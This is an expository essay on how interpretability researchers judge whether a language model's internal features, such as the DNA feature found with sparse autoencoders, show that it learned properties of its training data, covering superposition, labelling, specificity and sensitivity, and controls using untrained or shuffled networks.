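# Features as Evidence of What a Neural Network Learned from Its Training Data

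## What it means for a network to have learned a property of its data

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what happens inside neural networks. A neural network turns an input, such as text, into an output through layers of arithmetic. The arithmetic depends on numbers called weights, which a training algorithm adjusts gradually until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Nobody writes down the rules that the trained network follows, so to find out what it learned, researchers look for parts of it that respond to a recognisable property of the input, such as a unit that becomes active on Hebrew text. They commonly conclude that the network learned this property from its training data. This conclusion is often right, but it combines several claims, and evidence for one is seldom evidence for the others.

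In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer language model on The Pile, a large mixed collection of writing. The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. They found a feature in it, labeled A/1/2937, that becomes active on long strings of the capital letters A, T, C and G, the usual notation for DNA. Its activity closely follows a simple rule for recognizing DNA from its characters. When the feature is active, tokens such as AGT and GCC become more probable as the next output, and when the researchers switched it off, the model got worse at predicting the DNA that followed. A second model, trained on the same data from a different random starting point, contains a very similar feature, whose activity has a correlation of 0.92 with that of the first.

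Whether the model learned what DNA looks like depends first on what kind of thing the feature A/1/2937 is, and then on how much we take "learn" to imply.

### Directions, superposition and the sparse autoencoder

At each layer, a network computes a list of numbers, called activations, for its input. The list can be treated as a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per number. A neuron is a single entry in the list. The layer that Bricken and colleagues studied has 512 neurons, and most are poor units of explanation. One, for example, responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The DNA feature does not correspond to any single neuron. Even for the neuron whose activity most resembles the feature's, DNA makes up only a tiny fraction of the examples that activate it.

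A/1/2937 is a direction, a particular weighted combination of neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes each feature as having its own direction in activation space. When several features are present at once, the activation vector is roughly the sum of their directions, each multiplied by how strongly that feature is present. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. A network can therefore store more features than it has neurons, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. This causes some interference, because each active feature also looks like a weak activation of its neighbours.

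A network can store more features than it has dimensions with little interference when the features are rare. *Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrates this with a tiny network trained to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged like the points of a pentagon.

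*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives a still smaller example. A single number, h = f₁ − f₂, stores two independent features, each on (1) with probability p and otherwise off (0). A decoder that reads positive h as the first feature and negative h as the second is wrong only when both are on, which happens with probability p². It recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 95 per cent when p is 0.05. The best linear decoder never recovers more than half, however rare the features are. So a poor score from a linear readout does not show that a property is missing from the activations. Shi and colleagues also point out that neurons responding to more than one feature do not prove superposition, because each neuron will respond to both of two perpendicular features if their directions are at 45 degrees to the neuron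 axes.

If the interesting directions do not line up with neurons, somebody has to find them. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network built for this search. It tries to write every activation vector as a short sum:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here x is the activation vector for one token in its context, a list of 512 numbers in the model above. The vector b is a baseline that is the same for every input. Each dᵢ is a direction, a unit vector in the same space, and fᵢ(x) is a nonnegative number that gives the strength of that direction in x. The sum runs over all directions, but for any x nearly all the strengths are zero. For a token in a line of nucleotides, the term for direction 2937 might be large, a handful of smaller terms might represent other traits of the token, and the rest would be zero.

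The autoencoder computes the strengths as f(x) = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ). The matrix Wₑ has one row of weights per direction, bₑ shifts the threshold for each, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training then adjusts the weights, the biases and the directions to make the following loss small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation vector x and its reconstruction x̂, which is the right-hand side of the decomposition. The second term penalizes activity, weighted by a coefficient λ that the researcher chooses. Without this penalty, as Grindrod (2026) notes in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, such a wide hidden layer could simply copy its input. Because the directions have a fixed length, the autoencoder cannot reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate.

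Bricken and colleagues fitted their autoencoders to 8 billion activation vectors. The autoencoder with the DNA feature has 4,096 hidden units, eight for every neuron. Each hidden unit, called a latent, is only a candidate feature until someone tests it. The autoencoder receives only activations, with no "DNA" label and no information about what the language model goes on to output. A person or another model labels the latents afterwards by reading the texts on which they are active. A low loss also does not mean that the solution is unique. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes the result of this kind of training as a sparse basis that reconstructs the activations well but is not guaranteed to correspond to a unique set of concepts.

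Researchers use the word "feature" both for something inside the network and for what activates it in the input. The forum essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* quotes examples, some of which mix both uses in one paper. Philosophers distinguish the vehicle, which does the representing, from the content, which is what it represents. From here on, "feature" always means the vehicle, a direction or unit in the network. It supposedly represents a property of the data, meaning a regularity that one can state without mentioning the network, such as "this text is a nucleotide sequence".

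### How a decomposition becomes a claim about learning

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues explicitly connect features to learning. They list six things that a good decomposition would let researchers do. Four are to work out a feature's contribution to the output on a specific example, monitor the network for a feature, change behaviour predictably by changing features, and design inputs that activate a given feature. The other two are to show that the network "has learned certain properties of the data" and, separately, that it is using a property to produce its output on a specific example. The paper likens the latter to the evidence from influence functions, which estimate how much individual training examples matter to what a network computes.

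All six depend on the decomposition being good, and Bricken and colleagues give three conditions for that. Researchers must be able to describe when each feature is active, in terms that make sense on a diverse dataset, including inputs made up to test the description. They must also be able to say what changing the feature does further downstream, and this must fit the description. Finally, the features together must explain a significant portion of what the layer does. On this last condition, the run with the DNA feature scores 79 per cent, meaning that replacing the real activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction increases the loss by 21 per cent of the amount that deleting the layer's output would. With 131,072 latents, the score rises to 94.5 per cent. Bricken and colleagues advise treating such percentages with considerable caution, since they expect a long tail of features in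 which each further point of explained loss requires more features than the last.

These conditions are not enough to show that a network learned a property of its data. If a feature's activity fits a description, the property can be read from the network's activations, and if the feature's downstream effects are sensible, the property matters to the output. The share of the layer explained describes the dictionary as a whole and is weak evidence about any single latent. The DNA feature could be genuine in a dictionary that recovered a tenth of the loss, and a dictionary that recovers nearly all of it can still contain mislabeled latents. None of the conditions concerns the network before training, yet "learned" implies that training made a difference, and "of the data" implies that the difference came from the data. Bricken and colleagues were aware of this problem, although the list of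 conditions omits it. In a separate passage they ask whether their features reflect the model or merely the data, and they ran a control on a network with shuffled weights to find out.

### Carried, acquired, used, sourced

The conclusion that a network has learned a property of its data can be split into four claims, which makes it easier to see what a given experiment supports. A property is *carried* if someone can read it from the activations, regardless of how it got there. It is *acquired* if training caused the activations to represent it beyond what an untrained network would show. It is *used* if the network's outputs depend on that representation. It is *sourced* if identified training examples or corpus statistics are responsible for the feature.

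A network's activations can easily carry information about a property that the network has not learned. In Pythia-70m, a small open language model, the embedding table gives every token its starting vector, and these vectors begin as independent random draws. Random vectors in 512 dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another, so each token has a distinct signature before training starts. A classifier with labelled examples could memorise the signatures of AGT, GCC and other common nucleotide fragments, and then detect a good deal of DNA from the activations of a network that has learned nothing. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, fitted sparse autoencoders to Pythia-70m before and after training, and these explained about the same share of the variance in each. They estimated that the share could not have exceeded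 around 6 per cent if the activations had been random and unstructured. The structure they found in the untrained model came from regularities in the text, which remain detectable in the activations even when the weights are random.

To refute the claim that a network carries a property, researchers would have to show that no decoder predicts the property better than guessing on fresh inputs. In practice, they can show this only for a stated class of decoders, and the example of two features in one number shows why testing only linear decoders may not be enough. To refute the claim that the network acquired the property through training, they would have to show that an untrained network yields it just as well under the same procedure.

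Plural nouns pass that second test more easily than nucleotide fragments do. In the random table, "trucks", "lamps" and "balloons" start with unrelated vectors, so a direction common to all three, and to hundreds of other plurals, almost certainly comes from training. Pythia-70m has several such directions. To test whether the model uses them, Solinsky and Pakhomov first looked for features whose values differ clearly between sentences such as "The dog in the park" and "The dogs in the park". They then swapped a feature's value between the two sentences and measured how much this changed the model's preference for a singular or a plural verb, keeping the feature only if the swap covered more than a fifth of the gap. Only some features passed, so the model also learned features that mark plural nouns but have little or no effect on the verb when altered. Those features may affect something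 else, such as the choice of "they" over "it", which a test on verbs would miss.

A claim that a network uses a property must specify the output it is used for. The claim fails if removing or altering the feature leaves that output unchanged on inputs where the feature should matter, though even then another feature may have taken its place. In the model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the main Arabic-script feature doesn't fire on the common prefix "al-", but a different Arabic feature does.

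Switching off the DNA feature makes the model worse at predicting DNA, so the model uses the feature, but this experiment doesn't show which documents in The Pile caused it to form. The matching feature in the second model rules out a fluke of the random starting point, but it doesn't identify the documents either, because both models trained on the same corpus. For base64, a way of writing binary data as text, there is some evidence that no particular collection of documents is indispensable, since the same laboratory had earlier found a base64 neuron in models trained on somewhat different data. A claim that certain documents are the source of a feature would be refuted if someone removed them, trained the model again, and got the same feature at the same strength. Such a claim can be true even of a feature that the rest of the network never uses.

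The four claims therefore do not build on one another in a fixed order. An untrained network's output already depends on which token it receives, so a network can use a property without having acquired it. The claims differ in how an experimenter must test them. Observation is enough to show what a network carries, but showing what it uses requires intervening on its activations. Joshi and colleagues stress that observational evidence does not support claims about the effects of intervention, although interpretability papers often write as if it did. Showing what the network acquired requires varying the training, and identifying the source requires varying the training data. Existing scales of evidence mostly do not cover these last two claims. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels, from being statistically encoded up to an account that predicts the network's behavior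 in situations the account was not fitted to. All six levels concern the finished network, so a feature could meet every one while its origin remained unknown.

### When an inner state represents something

Philosophers of mind have long worked on the related question of what makes an inner state represent a thing rather than merely tend to occur alongside it. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) turns three criteria from that literature into tests for language models. A pattern of activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for the activations to misrepresent the property. Harding offers these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation and does not claim that they are strictly necessary and sufficient.

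The information criterion means the same as "carried". Harding measures it by mutual information, I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), which is the amount by which knowing the activations h reduces the uncertainty H about the property Z. If a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict Z from h, predicts well on new inputs, its performance gives a lower bound on the mutual information. Carrying information is not enough for representation, as Yetman (2025) illustrates in *Representation in large language models* with a street map of Toronto. The map carries information about the city's layout and about what ink the factory had in stock. It represents only the layout, because the ink plays no part in how people use the map to get around.

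Harding's use criterion matches "used" but adds a demanding test, which is to reduce the information about the property while leaving the activations otherwise unchanged, and see whether performance suffers. Leaving everything else unchanged is difficult. When a model fills the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us", the same activations may carry information about which nouns are singular and about how the sentence is structured, so an edit aimed at one can damage the other. Yetman would also object to the emphasis on performance. Someone who consistently reads a map with north and south reversed will reliably get lost but still has a map. By that standard, a feature that reliably produces wrong answers counts as used, and an experiment that looks only for falling accuracy could miss it.

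Unlike a mere correlation, a representation can be mistaken. Harding's example is a model that rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) discusses a puzzle about such errors from Jerry Fodor. If a state usually caused by dogs is also caused by a horse in bad light, why say that it represents dogs and is sometimes wrong, rather than that it correctly represents dogs-or-horses-in-bad-light? One influential answer, from Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske, is that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. In the classical version, that function comes from evolution. Nicholas Shea's more recent theory allows it to come from learning as well, so the theory can apply to neural networks.

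Training rewarded the model for predicting the next token, so the DNA feature's function, if it has one, is whatever it did that improved those predictions. Bricken and colleagues observed that the feature also fires on the characters '- in "5'-TCT", which are not DNA but signal that DNA comes next. "Nucleotide letters come next" may therefore be a better statement of its content than "this is DNA". On that reading, firing on a meaningless run of As and Ts would not be an error, provided more such letters followed.

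Of the four claims, the capacity for error goes mainly with "acquired", because error depends on a history of learning. This match is looser than the other two. Training can leave a direction in the activations that never helped with anything, and nothing would count as that direction being wrong. Error therefore requires a feature that training shaped *because* of what it did. In Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment about the importance of history, lightning in a swamp accidentally creates a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person. Similarly, a file of weights could arise by chance and match a trained model's number for number. It would carry and use everything the trained model does, but it would have acquired none of it. Nobody could tell the two apart by inspecting the finished network, so claims about acquisition require a comparison or a known history.

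*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which sets conditions for ascribing beliefs to a language model, finds the error criterion redundant for that purpose, and Yetman's conditions do not list it separately. But the criterion is hard to do without when asking what a network learned, because it is the only one of Harding's three criteria that refers to training. None of the three corresponds to "sourced". A function that comes from learning requires some history in which the state helped, but the nucleotides in that history could have come from thousands of genetics papers or from one very long file.

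## Matching a feature's activity to a property of the text

To find out what information a network's activations carry, researchers can run the network on a lot of text, record where a feature is active, and look for what those places have in common. They usually do this first because it doesn't require changing or retraining the network. For many features, the results are the only evidence anyone has.

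The approach is older than sparse autoencoders. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues reported that a single unit in a network trained on Amazon reviews, now known as the sentiment neuron, closely followed whether a review was positive or negative. The same year, David Bau and colleagues published Network Dissection, which compared the region of an image where a unit was active with regions that people had labelled as, for example, lamp or grass. Both projects could use existing human labels, but a sparse autoencoder's latents come unlabelled, so someone has to propose a label for each latent and then test it.

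The researcher first records the feature's strength on every token of a large and varied sample, then draws examples from the feature's whole range of activity. Bricken and colleagues divided the range between zero and a feature's maximum into 11 equal intervals and sampled from each, because many neurons that respond to unrelated things look consistent if one looks only at their strongest activations. The researcher then states a hypothesis specific enough that it could be wrong. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) complain in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that work on single units often stops before this step, with a picture or a list of examples that gives people a strong feeling of understanding, whether or not that understanding is accurate.

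The researcher then writes a proxy, an explicit rule that marks where the property occurs without using the network, and compares the feature with it in two ways. Specificity is how often the property is present when the feature fires, and sensitivity is how often the feature fires when the property is present. Statisticians usually call these precision and recall. In medicine, "specificity" means the share of healthy people who test negative. The equivalent measure would be of little use here because most properties of text are so rare that almost any feature stays inactive on nearly all the tokens that lack them.

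### A worked example

Suppose that 1,000 tokens in a sample of a million have some property, and that a feature fires on 1,200 tokens, of which 900 have it. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Property present | Property absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 900 | 300 | 1,200 |
| Feature silent | 100 | 998,700 | 998,800 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Specificity is 900/1,200, or 75 per cent, and sensitivity is 900/1,000, or 90 per cent. Treating both feature and property as simply on or off, the correlation between them is

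(900 × 998,700 − 300 × 100) / √(1,200 × 998,800 × 1,000 × 999,000) ≈ 0.82

When the property is rare, the correlation is almost exactly the square root of specificity times sensitivity, here √(0.75 × 0.90). A reader therefore cannot tell from the correlation alone which of the two is low.

Suppose that the feature's strength runs from 0 to 10, that all 300 mistaken firings are weaker than 3, and that 400 of the correct ones are stronger than 7. Someone who reads the top 20 examples, or even the top 400, finds the property every time and may conclude that the match is perfect, because the mistakes are all further down the list. The 100 missed tokens would not appear even on a complete list, because the feature did not fire on them. A far worse feature could produce the same top 400. If only those 400 of its 1,200 firings were correct, and the property occurred 10,000 times in the sample, its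 specificity would be 33 per cent and its sensitivity 4 per cent.

An extreme example can look unlike everything that normally activates a unit. Leavitt and Morcos repeat Ferenc Huszár's illustration of a neuron that responds to images of random noise. A method that computes the "optimal" image for this neuron may return a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the noise that activates it most.

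### Four features and their proxies

Bricken and colleagues ran this kind of test on features for DNA, Arabic script, Hebrew and base64. Each proxy is a log-likelihood ratio, log(P(s | context) / P(s)), which compares how probable a string s is in the hypothesised context with how probable it is in the corpus as a whole. For DNA, the numerator treats the string as random letters from A, T, C and G, each with probability 1/4. The denominator is the product of the frequencies of the string's tokens. If a six-letter string consists of two tokens that each account for one in 100,000 tokens in the corpus, the ratio before taking the log is (1/4)⁶ / 10⁻¹⁰, or about 2.4 million. By this estimate, the string is far more probable in DNA than in the corpus as a whole. Since a feature may also respond to earlier tokens, the proxy uses the highest ratio among strings that end at the current token.

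The base64 proxy works the same way with 64 permitted characters, each with probability 1/64. For Arabic and Hebrew, the researchers could use Unicode, the standard that numbers characters and reserves blocks of numbers for each script. They chose these features partly because such rules were easy to write. Another of their features seems to pick out text about fantasy games, for which a proxy would be much harder to write.

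Arabic script makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the Arabic feature is active. That share rises from 25 per cent where the feature is barely active to 98 per cent above a strength of 5. All ten random examples on which the DNA feature was active above a strength of 6 were DNA sequences. At lower strengths, the feature and the proxy for DNA text often disagreed, so the researchers read a sample of the disagreements. In all but two, the text was DNA that the proxy had missed, for instance because of the space in "TGG AGT". The feature detected DNA better than the proxy did, although it often missed the first few tokens of a sequence.

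| Feature | Correlation with its proxy | Correlation with the closest feature in a second model |
|---|---|---|
| DNA | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Hebrew | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 |

The correlations for the Hebrew and base64 features look low given how specific these features seem when strongly active. This is partly because other features respond to some of the same text. The model's tokenizer splits many Hebrew characters into two tokens, and another feature fires on the first one. In base64 text, another feature fires on single digits. The base64 proxy is also too broad, because it includes hexadecimal strings (digits and the letters A to F), which have their own feature.

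By the rule from the worked example, a feature that never fired wrongly but covered only 30 per cent of the tokens its proxy marks would have a correlation of about 0.55, and one that covered 14 per cent would have 0.38. These figures are only a rough guide because the published correlations use graded activity, but they show that a low correlation is compatible with high specificity. However, if a researcher blames the proxy for every disagreement, no result can count against the hypothesis. The researchers read the disagreements for DNA to check whether the proxy was at fault, but for base64 they say only that they *believe* it mostly is. A stronger check would be to exclude hexadecimal and single digits from the proxy and see whether the correlation rises.

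### Agreement with a second model and with a reader

The last column of the table compares features directly, without using a proxy. It measures how closely a feature's activity over about 40 million tokens matches that of the most similar feature in a second model, which was trained from a different random start and has its own autoencoder. The two Hebrew features match far better than the first matches the Hebrew proxy, so most of the mismatch with the proxy is not noise from one training run. This does not show that "Hebrew" is the right name for the feature, since both features could depart from the label in the same places.

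The four features are typical in having a counterpart. Across the whole dictionary, the median correlation between a feature and its closest match in the other model was 0.72, against 0.46 for neurons. Part of that gap may arise because each feature was compared with thousands of candidates and each neuron with only 512. The two models also shared an architecture and a training corpus, which makes this a fairly mild test of generality. Some evidence also comes from different models. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a hexadecimal neuron in models of another design, and other researchers had reported French and German features or neurons.

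To judge ordinary features as well as hand-picked ones, Adam Jermyn, one of the researchers, rated 412 activity intervals from 162 randomly chosen features and neurons without knowing which were which. He gave each interval a score out of 14, based on his confidence in an interpretation, how well it fitted the active tokens, how well it fitted the tokens that the unit made more likely, and how specific it was. The median was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neuron intervals, where 0 means that he could not form a hypothesis. Jermyn was the only rater and an author of the paper, but bias is unlikely to explain the result because the rating was blind and the gap was so large. The rubric gave no points for sensitivity, so a feature that missed most instances of its property could still have scored 14.

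### Automated descriptions and their scores

Nobody can read examples for millions of latents. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had the language model GPT-4 describe neurons in GPT-2 and tested each description by using it to predict the neuron's activity. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), Paulo, Mallen and colleagues built a cheaper version for sparse autoencoders. Their explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, receives 40 short passages with the active tokens marked and writes a description of what the passages have in common. A second model, the scorer, uses only this description to make predictions about other passages.

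There are three common ways to set the scorer's task. In *simulation*, the method that Bills and colleagues used, the scorer predicts how strongly the latent fires on each token, and the score is the correlation with the real strengths. In *detection*, it reads whole passages and decides which ones activate the latent. In *fuzzing*, it sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are in the right places. Suppose a latent fires on "bank" only in passages about rivers, but its description is "the word bank". The description could score well on fuzzing, because the marks fall on the right word, but it would score worse on detection, because the scorer would also select passages about money. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score for this reason. They also compared the scores with human ratings of 81 descriptions and found a rank correlation of 0.69 for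 fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Correlations of this size make the scores useful for sorting good descriptions from bad, but the score for any single latent may still be quite wrong.

The choice of examples matters as much as the choice of score. Descriptions based only on a latent's strongest examples were concise and good at rejecting passages where it was inactive, but they missed many of its weaker activations. Descriptions based on examples from the whole range covered more but were sometimes too vague to be useful. A researcher who both writes and tests descriptions with the strongest examples would never notice the missed weaker activations. Bricken and colleagues avoided this problem in their simulation test by having the language model Claude predict activity on passages from across the range. Claude did significantly better on features than on neurons.

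A description with a high detection score can still have low specificity. Paulo and colleagues tested each description on 100 passages that activate the latent and 100 that do not, although real latents are active in far fewer than half of passages. Suppose a latent is active in 1,000 of a million passages, and its description fits all of those but also 1 per cent of the rest. On the balanced test, the description would misclassify about one of the 200 passages. On the full million, it would fit nearly 11,000 passages, of which only 1,000 activate the latent. Even a perfect score is not evidence that training produced the latent, because these scores involve no comparison with an untrained network.

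### When the corpus misleads

A feature's measured specificity applies only to the kind of text used to measure it. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, show that examples from one narrow corpus can support a confident but badly misleading label. They studied neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated the neuron most strongly were about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, the top sentences were about neither, and one of them reads, "I take Kellan's business card from my pocket and stretch it over to Realm."

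Other neurons showed the same effect. The researchers labelled the top ten sentences for each of 25 neurons, mixed with random sets of sentences so that they didn't know which were which. They agreed that a pattern was present for 80 per cent of the neurons but only 14 per cent of the random sets. Each neuron showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across four corpora. The researchers also tested 33 random directions in the activation space and found patterns for 82 per cent of them. So a coherent list of top examples is no evidence that a direction is special.

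Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to geometry. BERT gives similar sentences similar activation vectors, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be close together and have something in common. Each corpus also occupies its own region of the space, so the furthest sentences differ between corpora. The labellers contributed too, since some found patterns far more readily than others. Some directions, however, had a stable meaning. The researchers split each corpus into five bands by a neuron's activity and tested whether a word became steadily more or less common from band to band. In any single corpus, this held for between 23 and 30 per cent of neuron–word pairs, compared with 1.7 per cent expected by chance. It held in all four corpora for 1.9 per cent of pairs, far more than chance would produce in four corpora at once.

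A mixed corpus such as The Pile reduces the danger but, as *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) acknowledges, does not remove it, because a neuron may reach its highest values in only one kind of text. Sampling the whole range of activity helps, and measuring specificity against a proxy for the property helps more, because it also counts the firings that don't fit the property.

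Even a varied corpus contains properties that nearly always occur together. The Arabic feature fires on Farsi and Urdu as well as Arabic, so its label refers to a script. In a corpus without Farsi and Urdu, the labels "Arabic language" and "Arabic script" would apply to almost the same tokens and get almost the same score. To separate them, a researcher needs text that has one property without the other, such as Urdu, or Arabic written in Latin letters. Automated descriptions have the same weakness. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a label's success at predicting activity does not show whether it describes what a direction does or something correlated with it, and that a label of the second kind may fail when the data change.

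### Latents that split and latents with holes

An autoencoder's size and settings affect which text each latent responds to. When Bricken and colleagues used 512 latents, one covered all base64 text. With 4,096, there were three: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary readable text. With 16,384, there were many more. They call this feature splitting. The model was the same each time, so a drop in a base64 latent's sensitivity from one autoencoder to the next doesn't show that the model represents base64 less well.

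Splitting does little harm if the researcher finds all the pieces. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, looked for the pieces of first-letter features in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Anyone can check a word's first letter, so the proxy matches the property exactly. They found one latent for words that start with a lowercase l and another for words that start with a capital L. They trained a classifier on the best latent for a letter, added the next best, and counted a split if the F1 score rose by more than 0.03. (F1 combines specificity and sensitivity into one number, which is 0.82 in the worked example.) *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes an autoencoder for hierarchies of features, uses the same threshold.

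Chanin and colleagues also found a more serious problem, which they call feature absorption. One latent seems to mean "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81, but it does not fire on the word "short", even though the activations clearly encode that word's first letter. A latent for "short" fires instead. Its direction contains only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the first latent's does, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it supplies a similar amount.

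The sparsity penalty explains why. Let d₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and d₂ the direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular, and suppose that the activation on "short" is d₁ + d₂. An autoencoder with a separate latent for each direction must set both to strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. If the "short" latent instead points along d₁ + d₂, it can rebuild the same vector alone at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are exact, so training favours the one with the lower penalty, and the "starts with S" latent comes to not activate on "short". Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four invented features. The autoencoder recovered each feature when all four occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only together with another, as "short" occurs only with "starts with S".

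They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. Latents also tended to be specific but insensitive when few were active at once, and sensitive but not specific when many were. Much of a latent's sensitivity therefore depends on choices researchers made when training the autoencoder.

It is hard to use descriptions to measure how common such holes are, because a poor result could come from either a bad latent or a bad description. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, used a method without descriptions. They gave a language model 15 passages that activate a latent, asked for ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages activated it. In a dictionary of a million latents for Gemma 2 2B, most of the latents they tested did well. Of the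 1,347 with an automated description score of at least 0.9, only 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. People then compared the failed passages with the originals, without knowing which were which. They rated 79 per cent of the failed passages indistinguishable from real examples, compared with 83 per cent of further real examples, so the failures came mostly from the latents rather than from the generated passages.

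The modest failure rate of about 6 per cent probably understates the problem, because Tian and colleagues excluded latents that were too rare or that failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. These exclusions removed almost four in five latents in this dictionary. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew wider, as one would expect from absorption.

Latents can also stop activating for reasons that have little to do with their labels. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) recorded which latents were active on a noun in sentences like "This is a shovel", then added adjectives one at a time. Some of the noun's latents stopped activating, even though a yellow shovel is still a shovel and one would expect the adjective only to add latents. The changes in which latents were active also did not match people's judgements of how much the concept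 had changed. Not every loss is an error, since a latent that was active on the bare noun might respond to something other than shovels, such as a noun that directly follows "a". But a sensitivity measured on bare nouns may not hold when adjectives are added.

### Descriptions in prose

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used a newer method that doesn't require a dictionary of latents. They trained one copy of a language model to turn an activation vector into a short English description, and another to turn the description back into a vector. The copies are scored on how close the rebuilt vector is to the original. According to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, the descriptions become more informative as reconstruction improves.

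Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to *identify* the activation. They imagine a description that lists words that activate the state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and also claims that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The second copy may need only the list of words, so replacing the claim about the model's choice with a false one in similar words might hardly change the score. Results from the original experiments fit this argument. Removing true claims about the text from a description hurt reconstruction more than removing false ones, but removing false claims close to the topic hurt more than removing remote ones. One would expect this order if the score rewards closeness to the topic. The rate of invented details also stayed flat during training.

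*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a separate replication, found that plausibility fell during training from 21 to 7.6 per cent when the descriptions started out plausible, and rose only from 0.08 to 0.7 per cent when they started out implausible. "Plausible" here means that a description fits the text, which is a weaker requirement than accurately describing the computation.

These descriptions can still provide evidence of what information a network carries. The copy that writes them receives the activation vector and not the text, so if it reports a detail that matches the text and that it could not easily have guessed, the vector probably carried that detail. But one correct report is not enough to estimate specificity or sensitivity. That requires choosing a property in advance and counting, over many tokens, how often the descriptions mention it when it is present and when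 it is absent.

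## Comparing trained networks with untrained and randomised ones

A feature with high specificity and sensitivity shows that a network's activations carry information about a property, but not that the network learned the property in training. For example, a latent may respond to the word "papers" because training gave that word its own direction. But any network, trained or not, receives "papers" as the same input vector every time, and this alone may be enough to produce the latent.

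Bricken and colleagues describe activations as reflecting both the distribution of the data and the way the model transforms it. Correlations in the text can survive the first part of a network whatever its weights are, and an autoencoder fitted to the resulting activations may simply recover them. The features also depend on the autoencoder, because researchers fit it to activations from a particular collection of text, which may differ from the text that trained the network.

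Researchers repeat the whole procedure on a network with the same architecture but untrained or scrambled weights, to separate the network's contribution from that of the text. Any result that also appears in this second network is not evidence of learning.

### Shuffling the weights of a one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues made their comparison network by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix in the trained model, then fitted an autoencoder to the shuffled network's activations. Each shuffled matrix contains the same numbers, so any difference in the results must come from how the weights are arranged and not from their size.

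Many of the resulting latents respond to a single token, such as "span", "file", "nature" or the full stop. Others fire on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code or LaTeX (a typesetting language), and the researchers could not find interpretations of these that made much sense. The trained model, by contrast, has many features that each respond to a range of related tokens, such as the Arabic and DNA features. Bricken and colleagues conclude that training creates richer structure in the activations than the distribution of tokens alone would.

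When Bricken and colleagues had Claude predict latents' activity from written descriptions, the latents of the shuffled model had a higher median score than those of the trained model, because more of them were single-token latents. Bricken and colleagues count a latent as single-token if it is most active on the same token in all 20 examples from its top interval of activity. In the shuffled model, these latents often responded only to that token even when they were barely active, so a description like "the word *file*" predicted their activity very well. Among the remaining latents, those of the trained model scored higher, and those of the shuffled model scored about as badly as ordinary neurons.

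The trained model also did better on two other measures. In one, Claude read a latent's description and judged which tokens the latent would make more likely as the next output. Half the tokens on the list were random, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The median accuracy was 74 per cent for the trained model's features, 53 per cent for its neurons and 50 per cent for the shuffled model's latents. This is better evidence about the network than a description score, because the autoencoder receives no information about what the network does after the layer it reads. If a feature fires on Hebrew and also makes Hebrew characters more likely, the text alone cannot explain the match.

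The other measure was human rating, but the scoring put the shuffled model at a disadvantage. Three of the 14 points are for sensible effects on the output, and latents in a network with shuffled output weights get none of them. Even a latent that perfectly detected the word "file" could therefore score at most 11.

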